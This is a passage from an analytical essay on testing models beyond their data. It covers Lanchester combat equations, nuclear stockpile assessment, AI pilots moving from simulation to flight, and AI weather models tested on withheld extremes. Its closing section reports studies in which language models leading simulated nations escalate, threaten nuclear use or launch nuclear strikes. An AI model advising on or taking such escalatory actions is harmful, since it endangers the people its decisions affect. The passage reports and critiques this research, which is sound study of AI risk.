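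dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB.

Now aA − bB stays constant, which gives the linear law, and the larger force has only 200 survivors. Changing the equation doubles the winner's losses from 400 to 800, even though the armies are the same.

Choosing between the laws requires daily figures for both sides, which few battles provide. Two exceptions are Kursk, the 1943 tank battle on the Eastern Front, and the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither law fitted the Ardennes data. For Kursk, when only the forces that fought each day are counted, the linear law accounted for about 62 percent of the variation in losses and the square law for 29 percent. *Fitting Lanchester equations to the battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that a variety of Lanchester models fitted about equally well,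 which helps explain why earlier studies had favoured different ones.

The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests of the equations on the institute's data, none of which could establish the square law. The institute has a rival model, but other researchers ran eight of the tests without its knowledge. As with the epidemic models that fitted the same early cases, equations that fit one battle well may still predict a larger or longer one badly.

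### Testing combat models on history

The military historian Trevor Dupuy wanted analysts to test every combat model on past battles. In *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (1990), he proposed that a model should predict the right winner about four times out of five. He also proposed that its average losses and rates of advance over five battles should be within a factor of about 1.5 of the real averages.

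Dupuy described how analysts at NATO's military headquarters in the early 1960s tested a model called ATLAS on the German invasion of Western Europe in May 1940. The Allies had more troops and tanks, and in the simulation they ended the campaign on the Rhine. Germany actually defeated France in six weeks. The analysts adjusted the model and ran it again, and this time the Allies reached Berlin. They concluded that weapons had changed too much for 1940 to be a useful test. Dupuy thought they should have rejected the model, because it could not represent German strategy or the difference in skill between the armies.

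Dupuy distrusted peacetime trials because they lack fear. His best evidence came from David Rowland, a British analyst who noticed that defenders' rifle fire stopped almost every attack in field exercises, although many real attacks had succeeded. Rowland studied more than 100 small battles from the Boer War and the two world wars. He found that troops' performance under real fire was worse by a factor of 7 to 10, on top of the usual allowance for the difference between a firing range and the field. More exercises could not supply this kind of evidence about how performance in exercises relates to performance in combat. But the evidence concerns frightened people, so it does not transfer directly to a gun that software aims.

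Dupuy's own approach could also lead to errors. He advised suspicion of historical cases that did not fit the pattern, since they might be bad history, but this could lead analysts to dismiss evidence against a bad model. He also thought it relatively easy to adjust for new weapons, which is doubtful for weapons nobody has fought with. In a later test of his model, the Dupuy Institute first ran each battle with both sides equally effective, then calculated their relative effectiveness from the result and ran the battle again with that value. Only the first run was a fair test, because the second used information from the battle it was supposed to predict, and no such information exists for a future war.

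### The RAND critique and the Gulf War

Davis and Blumenthal complained in *The Base of Sand Problem*, a 1991 paper for the research organisation RAND, that the Department of Defense was building ever more elaborate models on a weak understanding of combat, and they wanted more research on war itself. A 1975 RAND study, quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), had already called for moving talent from building models to empirical work.

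Part of the dispute is over whether to include qualitative factors such as morale, which are hard to measure. Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, argued for including them, despite critics who think this makes a model less rigorous. He has a good point, because a model without morale in effect gives every army the same morale. Defenders of the Army's simulations reply that most of them exist to train staffs, which does not require accurate predictions. An Army handbook from the late 1990s likewise told users never to validate war plans with training simulations.

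Forecasts of American losses in the 1991 Gulf War could be checked unusually quickly. In December 1990 Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used a combat model to forecast roughly 3,000 to 16,000 American casualties, including about 1,000 to 4,000 deaths. About 150 Americans died in combat and fewer than 500 were wounded, so even the bottom of his casualty range was about five times too high. The political scientist John Mearsheimer did better without a detailed simulation. Two days before the bombing began, he predicted that the United States would win within a week of ground fighting and lose fewer than 1,000 lives. The ground war lasted 100 hours.

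The Dupuy Institute cites a newspaper column from that February headlined "Most Experts Really Blew It This Time". Much of the error probably came from assumptions about how well and how willingly Iraqi troops would fight after more than five weeks of bombing. Mearsheimer had judged the Iraqi army poor, and this mattered more than a count of its tanks. His success is only modest evidence that judgement predicts better than models. Many people made forecasts, so some were likely to come close, and his forecast of "fewer than 1,000" deaths would still have been right if six times as many people had died.

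### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The US nuclear stockpile is a much better case for simulation. The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992. Its weapons laboratories have since assessed every year whether the weapons would still work, using simulations, smaller experiments and the records of more than 1,000 earlier tests.

They compare margins with uncertainties. In a typical modern weapon, a first stage must release enough energy to set off a second. The margin, M, is the expected energy of the first stage minus the least that the second needs, and the uncertainty, U, covers the possible errors in both figures. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, the expected energy is 10, the minimum is 7 and the errors could add up to 1.5. Then

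M/U = (10 − 7)/1.5 = 2,

so the margin is twice as large as the uncertainty. If ageing reduced the expected energy to 8, the ratio would fall to about 0.67, and the engineers could no longer rule out failure. They could then try to restore the margin, for example by replacing a part, or reduce the uncertainty with better experiments.

The laboratories check their simulations piece by piece. They X-ray implosions in which another metal replaces plutonium, and they compress small amounts of real plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. To study ageing, they mixed in a faster-decaying form of plutonium, which caused decades' worth of radiation damage in a few years. They can also simulate an old test and compare the result with the original measurements.

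This supports the transfer assumption in a way that Lanchester's equations cannot. Plutonium obeys the same physical laws in an experiment and in a weapon, and unlike an enemy, it does not adapt to defeat the model. The engineers also try to keep each weapon close to a design that worked in a real explosion. Combat modellers have no comparable laws for soldiers, and a peacetime experiment on one unit leaves out the fear that Rowland found mattered so much.

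Critics have still had serious doubts. In 1987 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory told Congress that about a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, replied that most of those designs had not been tested thoroughly enough to begin with. His reply supports keeping old, well-tested designs, but it is less reassuring about new designs or many small changes to old ones. In 1999 Paul Robinson, who directed the Sandia laboratory, warned the Senate that giving up tests meant living with uncertainty. The ratio M/U does not remove this problem, because U includes only the errors that somebody has thought of. The assessment also covers only the weapon, so it is not evidence of how leaders or warning systems would behave in a nuclear war.

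### AI pilots from simulation to flight

AI pilots fall between these two cases, since the physics of flight is well known but an enemy's behaviour is not. In August 2020 an AI agent called Falco beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the simulator in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. It combined an open-source flight model with their own software and ran much faster than real time, which let Falco's developers train the agent on at least 4 billion examples.

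Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reported several simplifications that helped Falco. Falco received perfect information about both aircraft. It did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long, instead of firing a gun. Both sides routinely broke the training rule against passing within 500 feet of each other, but the human had spent years learning to obey it. Falco was better at the simulated task, but its aim depended on information that no real sensor supplies perfectly.

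DARPA then moved its AI pilots to the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard who could take over. In December 2022, agents from DARPA and another programme made 12 test flights in it, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but no major problems. One known gap was that the simulations had no rules to stop an agent from overloading the airframe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the team added such rules before the live dogfights.

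The dogfights against a crewed F-16 took place in September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour and that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI. The team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so moving from simulator to aircraft took a lot of work. Officials would not reveal who won, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), so the public evidence is much better on safe flying than on fighting skill. The head of the test pilot school also said that there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

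These flights left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A had not yet worked with real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The sensor gap has since narrowed. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes how an AI agent used live infrared sensor data to steer the aircraft towards an airborne target in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. If no attempt failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 11 percent against similar targets. That estimate would not cover an enemy who used decoys or jamming. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) warns that there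 is little theory of how AI models behave when their data are noisy or corrupted.

A 2025 project called Have Remy tested whether agents trained in simple simulations could evade missiles in a real aircraft. The engineers randomised the training conditions, hoping that real conditions would fall within the range the agents had already met. Aerospace America reports that the best of several dozen agents moved up through increasingly realistic simulators, and that at least five reached a final set of about six flights. Most manoeuvres were as expected, but one agent surprised the crew by banking right and pushing the nose away to turn left. Participants agreed that the agents had made the transition to real flight.

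The aircraft was real but the missiles were simulated, so the flights checked the model of how an F-16 moves but not the model of the missiles. A real missile that behaved differently from its model could still have hit every time. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) had a similar limit. The first real flights of its small interceptor were difficult, but when it chased a virtual target, it flew much as it had in simulation. Approaches from behind had worked best in simulation, but the angle of approach did not necessarily matter in eight real flights against a moving virtual target.

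### Combining simulators of different fidelity

Testers can usually combine several kinds of simulation with real flights. The X-62A teams began with software alone, then connected real hardware to a simulation, and only then flew. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) propose treating results from different levels of fidelity as one body of evidence. In their example, a program finds people and vehicles in drone video, and they vary the fidelity by blurring the video or using a drone with a worse camera. They also want testers to measure how the simulators differ and how those differences affect performance, and say that methods for combining the results still need adapting to AI.

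A simple method corrects a cheap simulator with a few runs of an expensive one:

estimate = average of all cheap runs + average of (expensive − cheap) on matched runs.

Suppose an interceptor succeeds in 80 percent of 100,000 runs of a fast simulator. The testers repeat 50 of these scenarios in a slow simulator. The interceptor fails in four where it had succeeded and succeeds in one where it had failed, so the average difference is −3/50, or −6 percentage points. The combined estimate is therefore 74 percent. Its standard error is about 4.4 points, compared with about 6.2 points for the 50 slow runs alone.

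The correction adjusts the estimate to match the expensive simulator's results, but testers would need matched runs from a war to adjust it to match real combat. If both simulators leave out the same kind of jamming, their results may agree closely and both be wrong.

### Generating extremes that nobody has seen

Weather researchers also need events that are missing from their records, and they have two good ways to make a simulator produce them. The first, rare-event sampling, stops runs early if they are not heading toward the event and copies those that are. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs pass a first temperature threshold. The program copies each of them ten times with tiny differences, and 10 of the new 100 pass a second threshold. It copies those 10 in the same way, and 10 of the resulting 100 pass a third. Each copy counts for a tenth of the run it came from, so the estimated probability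 of passing all three thresholds is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. This produces ten examples from 300 partial runs, whereas ordinary simulation would need about 10,000 full runs.

The hard part is telling which runs are promising. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained an AI weather model on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a physics-based climate model, then used its forecasts to choose which PlaSim runs to copy. With 400 runs, they matched heatwave statistics from 50,000 ordinary runs for France and the American Midwest. A standard method, which judged runs by their current temperature, failed for events rarer than about once in 100 years and wrongly suggested an upper limit to the heat.

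When the AI model simulated the weather by itself, it got the frequencies wrong even for events expected once a decade. It was still useful as a guide because PlaSim simulated the heatwaves, so a poor forecast would mainly waste runs. The 400 runs therefore provide good evidence about heatwaves in PlaSim, but Lancelin and colleagues leave open how well PlaSim's rare events match real ones.

The second way is to search directly for a disaster. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022, and looked for small changes that would have sent it into the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy went in 2012. Their program repeatedly adjusted the starting weather to reduce

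(forecast − target)² + α × (change to the starting weather)²,

plus a term to suppress noise. The forecast and target here describe the depth of the storm at a chosen point on the coast. Because the program could calculate how each change in the starting weather affected the result, it could improve the changes step by step, 1,000 times, instead of trying them at random.

The search found a storm with a central pressure of 919 hectopascals, deeper than Sandy's 940. The result depends on α, which the researchers chose. Multiplying it by five gave a storm about as deep as Sandy, while setting it to zero gave one of 896 hectopascals. The same search also turned four other hurricanes into storms deeper than Sandy. But none of 1,000 runs with random changes to Fiona's starting weather came close to 919 hectopascals, and the method gives no probability for such a storm. The grid was also too coarse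 to represent the core of a hurricane. In the model, the unaltered Fiona had a pressure near 985 hectopascals for much of the period, when the real figure was about 930 to 935. Finer versions of the model still produced a storm deeper than Sandy, which is encouraging, but they belong to the same family of models.

A military tester could use the same kind of search to find attacks that defeat an air-defence program in simulation, then stage one with real drones and a real radar. If the program failed again, the tester would have found a real fault, even if the simulator was wrong in other ways. A search that found nothing would be much weaker evidence, because the simulator might leave out whatever makes the program fail.

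A program trained on artificial data can also learn tactics that work only under the simulator's assumptions. Suppose developers train a program to command troops on a million battles generated with Lanchester's square law. If its 1,000 soldiers fight 800 enemies in two groups of 400, one after the other, it loses about 175 soldiers, compared with 400 if they fight all the enemies at once. The program therefore learns to take risks to divide the enemy. Under the linear law, it would lose 800 soldiers either way, so the risks would gain it nothing. Training on another million square-law battles would reinforce the tactic, and testing on battles from the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem. The developers could train the program on both laws and keep only the tactics that work under each, but the Ardennes data fitted neither law, so even those tactics might fail in a real battle.

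## Experiments that withhold the extremes from training

Researchers can test the transfer assumption directly in a regime for which data exist. They train a model on data that exclude that regime, then test it on the excluded data. The model is in much the same position as a military system trained only on peacetime data, except that the researchers have data to check its results against.

To interpret the result, researchers need to compare the model with two other copies. One is trained on all the data, which shows how hard the extreme cases are even when training includes extremes. The other is trained with the extremes left in and an equal amount of ordinary data removed, which shows whether a poor result comes from losing the extremes or just from having less data.

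AI weather forecasting is the best-measured case because forecasts can be checked against observed weather every day, all over the world. An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state a few hours later, then uses its own prediction as the next input. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. The version they use starts in 1979.

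### Removing the strongest tropical cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the AI model FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015. They trained five copies on each version, with different random starting values, and tested the resulting 25 models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and counted a storm as Category 5 if that pressure stayed below 970 hectopascals in ERA5 for at least 12 hours.

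| Training data | What the team removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter of the samples, none with a strong storm | About as good as with the full data |
| No strong storms | Every sample with tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals (roughly Category 3–5), also a quarter | Far too weak, with pressure barely falling below 980 |
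| No strong Western Pacific storms | Such samples from that ocean only | Many Pacific storms well below 970 |
| No strong North Atlantic storms | Such samples from that ocean only | Many Atlantic storms well below 970 |

For example, the team made 255 forecasts of 2023's Hurricane Lee with each version, from slightly different starting conditions. Lee reached Category 5 in almost all the forecasts from the versions trained on the full data or with data removed at random. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first, and its central pressure never fell below 980 hectopascals in five days. When the team started this version from storms that were already very strong, it forecast that they would weaken towards the strengths in its training data.

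The version trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, on Category 1–2 storms and on the tracks of the Category 5 storms. An evaluator who looked only at these usual scores would have missed the problem and approved it.

The results for single oceans are more encouraging. Tropical cyclones work in much the same way in the Pacific and the Atlantic, and FourCastNet could apply what it had learned in one ocean to the other. Deep mid-latitude storms did not help it forecast tropical cyclones, even though many with pressures below 988 hectopascals stayed in the training data. These storms draw their energy from a different process, and their winds relate differently to their pressure.

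This experiment tested only one fairly old model and one kind of extreme. Training each copy took about a week on four high-end processors, so the whole experiment used about 700 processor-days, and few teams will repeat it with larger models. The result also may not hold for every type of model. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall generator trained without the 96 most extreme storm windows. It still produced storms beyond the limits of its training data, though its developers had instructed it to produce an extreme storm.

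### Dubai's rain and the storms elsewhere

In April 2024, about 60 millimetres of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide. The highest figure for that area in the training data of three leading AI models was 33 millimetres. Two of them, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. The models might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they might have learned from similar, stronger storms elsewhere, which the paper calls translocation. The team capped the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres per 12 hours, left Dubai's own data unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the result. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, although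 it still got the pattern of winds and pressure right. If it had been extrapolating from Dubai's own weather, changing the rain elsewhere should not have affected the forecast.

This is good evidence that GraphCast borrows. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the experiment capped the rain instead of removing the storms. The altered data falsely taught the model that such storms never bring more than 30 millimetres of rain. The cyclone experiment didn't have this flaw.

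A forecast can also be too low for reasons other than missing examples. The third model, FuXi, predicted a peak of only about 25 millimetres five days ahead but 44 millimetres one day ahead, with the same training data. The team attributed most of the difference to smoothing, which blurs small, intense features and gets worse in FuXi's longer forecasts. GraphCast also forecast only 30 to 60 millimetres for five storms that each produced 90 or more, even though its training data included a similar storm that produced 126.

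The Dubai case shows that the word "unprecedented" can be misleading. An event with no precedent in one place may have many in a global model's training data, as *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) notes.

### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used extremes from later years, so they did not need to remove any from the training data. They defined a record for each place and calendar month from the data for 1979–2017, then looked for times in 2018 and 2020 that broke it. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, though one heatwave can account for thousands of these.

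Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all 2020 weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was better at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and the shortfall grew with the margin by which a record was broken. The researchers concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation.

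Four papers in October 2026 complicated this conclusion. One of their main objections concerns what a single-number forecast means. Suppose tomorrow's high will be 36 degrees with 80 percent probability and 42 with 20 percent, and the local record is 40. Developers often train a model to minimise the squared error, which for a forecast f is on average

0.8 (f − 36)² + 0.2 (f − 42)².

This is smallest at f = 37.2, the average of the possible outcomes. The best forecast by this measure therefore never predicts a record, even though a record has a one-in-five chance of occurring, and it is 4.8 degrees too low whenever one does. This is another case of the bias that comes from selecting by outcome.

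A probabilistic model produces an ensemble, which is a set of possible forecasts. In an ensemble of 50, about 10 would show 42 degrees, and the user would see a 20 percent chance of a record. The same information can therefore look like a useful warning in an ensemble and a failure to extrapolate in another format.

### The October 2026 replies

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the European centre's physics ensemble over land in 2022. The scores covered all days, so they penalized false alarms as well as misses. For forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34 percent better than the physics ensemble on heat records and 34–41 percent better on cold records. At ten days, these advantages shrank to 2–10 percent for heat and 9–17 percent for cold.

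For heat, the AI models' advantage in two-day forecasts grew to 55–62 percent when the threshold was two standard deviations beyond the old record. This is limited evidence of extrapolation, because only 28 observations were that extreme, and some probably came from the same heatwave. The physics ensemble also predicted such extremes about eight times too often, so much of the AI models' advantage came from fewer false alarms. The results for extreme cold are more convincing, because all four AI ensembles also did better on the records that occurred.

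The AI ensembles did less well on wind. Three of the four beat the physics ensemble by 16 to 19 percent at two days, but the fourth, a deliberately small model, was 29 percent worse. At ten days and the most extreme threshold, two of those three were about 5 percent worse than the physics ensemble.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) measures how often ensembles missed a heat record entirely, meaning that the record was hotter than every member's forecast. The physics ensemble missed 39 to 45 percent of the records in 2022, compared with 9 to 21 percent for two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction, fitted on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the physics ensemble's misses to 9 to 16 percent. Most of its misses therefore came from correctable errors, such as too narrow a spread,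 although the AI ensembles still had better overall scores. The AI ensembles also did better against 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records were hotter than every AI member's forecast.

The choice of reference data also matters, because nobody measures the weather everywhere. ERA5 is one estimate of what happened, and the starting conditions of the European centre's own forecasts are another. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the records that ERA5 showed for 2020 and measured the errors of the same two-day forecasts against both estimates.

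| Typical error on records | GraphCast | HRES |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, against ERA5 | 1.42 °C | 2.27 °C |
| Heat, against the European centre's starting conditions | 1.40 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Wind, against ERA5 | 1.59 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| Wind, against the European centre's starting conditions | 1.51 m/s | 1.16 m/s |

HRES does better on wind whichever reference is used, but for heat the better model depends on the reference. Zhang and colleagues had judged each model mainly against the data it came from, which for heat amounts to comparing 1.42 with 0.87.

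The fourth choice is how to weigh different mistakes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the lead author of the April study, found that HRES missed 47 percent of heat records, and 65 percent of its record forecasts were false alarms. Aurora, an AI model, missed 73 percent, but only 29 percent of its record forecasts were false alarms. HRES generally came first on a score that ignored false alarms, and Aurora on one that penalised them heavily. The paper then corrected for each model's tendency to predict too many or too few records, which left their forecasts about equally informative. An air-defence commander likewise cannot say which of two models is better without deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack.

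These replies weaken the claim that AI models cannot forecast records, but the difference between forecasting an average and forecasting a single possible outcome does not fully explain the April results. In the temperature example, suppose a physics model produces one run, drawn from the same probabilities as the weather. On days that reach 42 degrees, four runs in five will still show 36, so the runs average 37.2, the same 4.8 degrees too low. HRES must have had some other advantage. The gap was also largest for short forecasts, where the possible outcomes are closest together and averaging should matter least. The reference data probably explain much of the temperature gap, but the single-number AI models do seem to have a real weakness in forecasting wind.

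AI forecasts of tropical cyclones show a similar split. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI ensemble forecast storm positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, but still underestimated peak winds. WeatherNext Cyclones, another AI model, was also trained on a database of past cyclones and beat leading operational models on both track and intensity for storms in 2023–2025, according to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*.

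None of these evaluations of AI ensembles removed the extremes from training. The models were trained on decades of heatwaves and cyclones worldwide, so they may have relied on events in other regions, as GraphCast did for Dubai. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the cyclone study with a modern ensemble.

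### What carries over to war

Weather is an easier case than war because the same physical laws govern a Category 1 and a Category 5 storm. Even so, FourCastNet could not forecast Category 5 storms when trained only on weaker ones. In war, the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome may itself change, as with the column of trucks. An enemy, unlike a storm, may also change course because someone has forecast its path.

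Weather models also get unusually complete inputs. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that the best AI models still rely on physics models for their training data and usually for their starting conditions. Those physics models turn scattered measurements into a full picture of the atmosphere. No comparable model can infer the positions and intentions of an enemy who is hiding them.

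For these reasons, a failure in weather should worry military users more than a success should reassure them. The most useful positive finding is probably that models can apply what they learn from storms in one ocean to storms in another. A recogniser for a war in the Pacific might likewise learn from footage of a war in Europe if the vehicles, sensors and camouflage work in similar ways. But the results for middle-latitude storms caution against choosing training examples by their size, because a large war with different weapons may be less useful for training than a small one with the same weapons.

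### Withholding a regime in other fields

Zhang and colleagues cite work that found the same difficulty with unfamiliar inputs in image classification, protein research and large language models. The eye-disease models tested on an unfamiliar type of camera are a medical example. General Simpson's missile recogniser was in effect an accidental experiment of this kind, but it had no second copy trained on both views for comparison.

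A military developer could run a proper version of this experiment with existing footage. It could, for example, remove all recordings made in heavy smoke, train a recogniser on the rest, and compare it with one trained on all the footage and another trained on a random selection the same size as the reduced set. The developer could also train a copy without the smoke footage from just one region, to test whether the recogniser can apply what it learned from smoke in other regions.

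A system that advises leaders in a crisis is harder to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the leaders had chosen differently. The experiment would therefore have to score the forecasts the advice depends on, such as the probability that the other side will mobilise or open fire within a week.

If developers tried to filter out every crisis in which the two sides' forces exchanged fire and keep the milder ones, they would miss some of the text about the severe ones. A strong storm occupies a few known dates in a weather archive, but a famous crisis turns up in memoirs, textbooks, novels and the doctrine that officers wrote in response to it. It would be safer to train a language model only on text written before a certain date and test it on later crises. That cutoff would also exclude later changes in technology and politics, so the developers should test the model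 on both mild and severe crises after the date. If it did well on the mild ones and badly on the severe ones, the passage of time alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

The test questions should use only what officials knew at the time. They should also include crises that did not escalate, so that the test measures false alarms. The developers should ask for probabilities rather than a single most likely outcome, which could hide a serious risk, as an average temperature can.

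The main difficulty would be the small number of cases. Twenty storms were enough for Sun and colleagues because the failure was almost total. With 30 severe crises, a drop from 24 correct forecasts to 6 would be just as clear, but a drop from 24 to 21 could easily be due to chance. Training a large language model from scratch several times would also be very expensive. The developers could use small models, but would then have to argue that large ones behave the same way. Training an existing model further would be cheaper, but the model might still retain information about the withheld crises from its original training.

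## Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't test a language model's advice in a real nuclear crisis, so they invent crises and have models play through them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But armed forces already use language models, and even a model that makes no decisions can write the summaries and options that leaders see.

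### The first games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which one language model played eight fictional nations dealing with each other over 14 days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a second model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in games that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each simulation ten times. Most of the models escalated even when the game began peacefully, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on people's ratings. It was also the least similar of the five to the models companies deploy.

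Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, in which players had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. The experts are a useful reference point, but players in a game don't feel the fear of a real war, so their choices are not a record of how leaders behave in one.

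*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) showed how easily such results change. Elbaum and Panter reran the peaceful version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, telling each nation to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, cut the score by up to 48 percent. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

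That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The original prompt led to an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per nation, or about six across all ten games, so the fall to zero under the new prompt rests on very few events. The new prompt also asked for the behaviour the researchers were measuring, and they did not score whether each nation achieved its aims. An adviser who always de-escalates would do well on this measure, but might still invite an attack that a firm threat would have deterred. If 50 words can halve the escalation score, a careless user can presumably raise it with different wording.

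### Payne's nuclear games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead nuclear-armed states against each other in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

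Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95 percent). No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9 percent of choices.

The 95 percent figure may be too high. Payne gave every action a hidden score and set the threshold for tactical use at 450. Two of the actions above that threshold are a threat to attack cities (850) and a final warning (950), so a game could apparently cross it without a nuclear explosion.

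The rules also favoured escalation, so a human who wanted to win would have had good reason to escalate too. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a big enough lead won the game. In all seven scenarios, players were warned of serious consequences for a leader who lost or looked weak, and in one they were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy was ready.

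Payne found that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. Because all the models played by the same rules, this is good evidence that they differ, but it does not show how often any of them would use nuclear weapons under rules that rewarded restraint.

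GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under a deadline. It passed the 450 mark in one of its six open-ended games and won none of them. In its eight games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it passed the mark every time and won six. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, such as an imminent first strike or a plot to overthrow the government, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would be a simple way to separate them. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times because a rule that simulated accidents replaced its choice with a more escalatory one.

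### The same model in three studies

Jensen and colleagues asked shorter questions and far more of them. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team varied the country that the model advised and added sentences such as a warning that the country's survival was at stake. This produced 9,514 prompts, which they put to eight models five times each. In the escalation scenarios, the model could avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent.

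*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests models on a single decision. The model advises Alpha, one of two nations and the only one with nuclear weapons, on the last move of a board game that Alpha's leaders expect to win. A nuclear launch destroys the enemy, wins the game and cannot provoke retaliation. Touchent ran nine models through three versions of the game in four languages, 30 times each.

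GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies from 2026, with these results.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a written crisis | Nuclear use in less than 0.01 percent of answers, nuclear threats in about 15 percent |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Passed the mark for tactical nuclear use in 1 of 6 games |
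| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | Passed it in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Make the last move against an enemy without nuclear weapons | Launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs |

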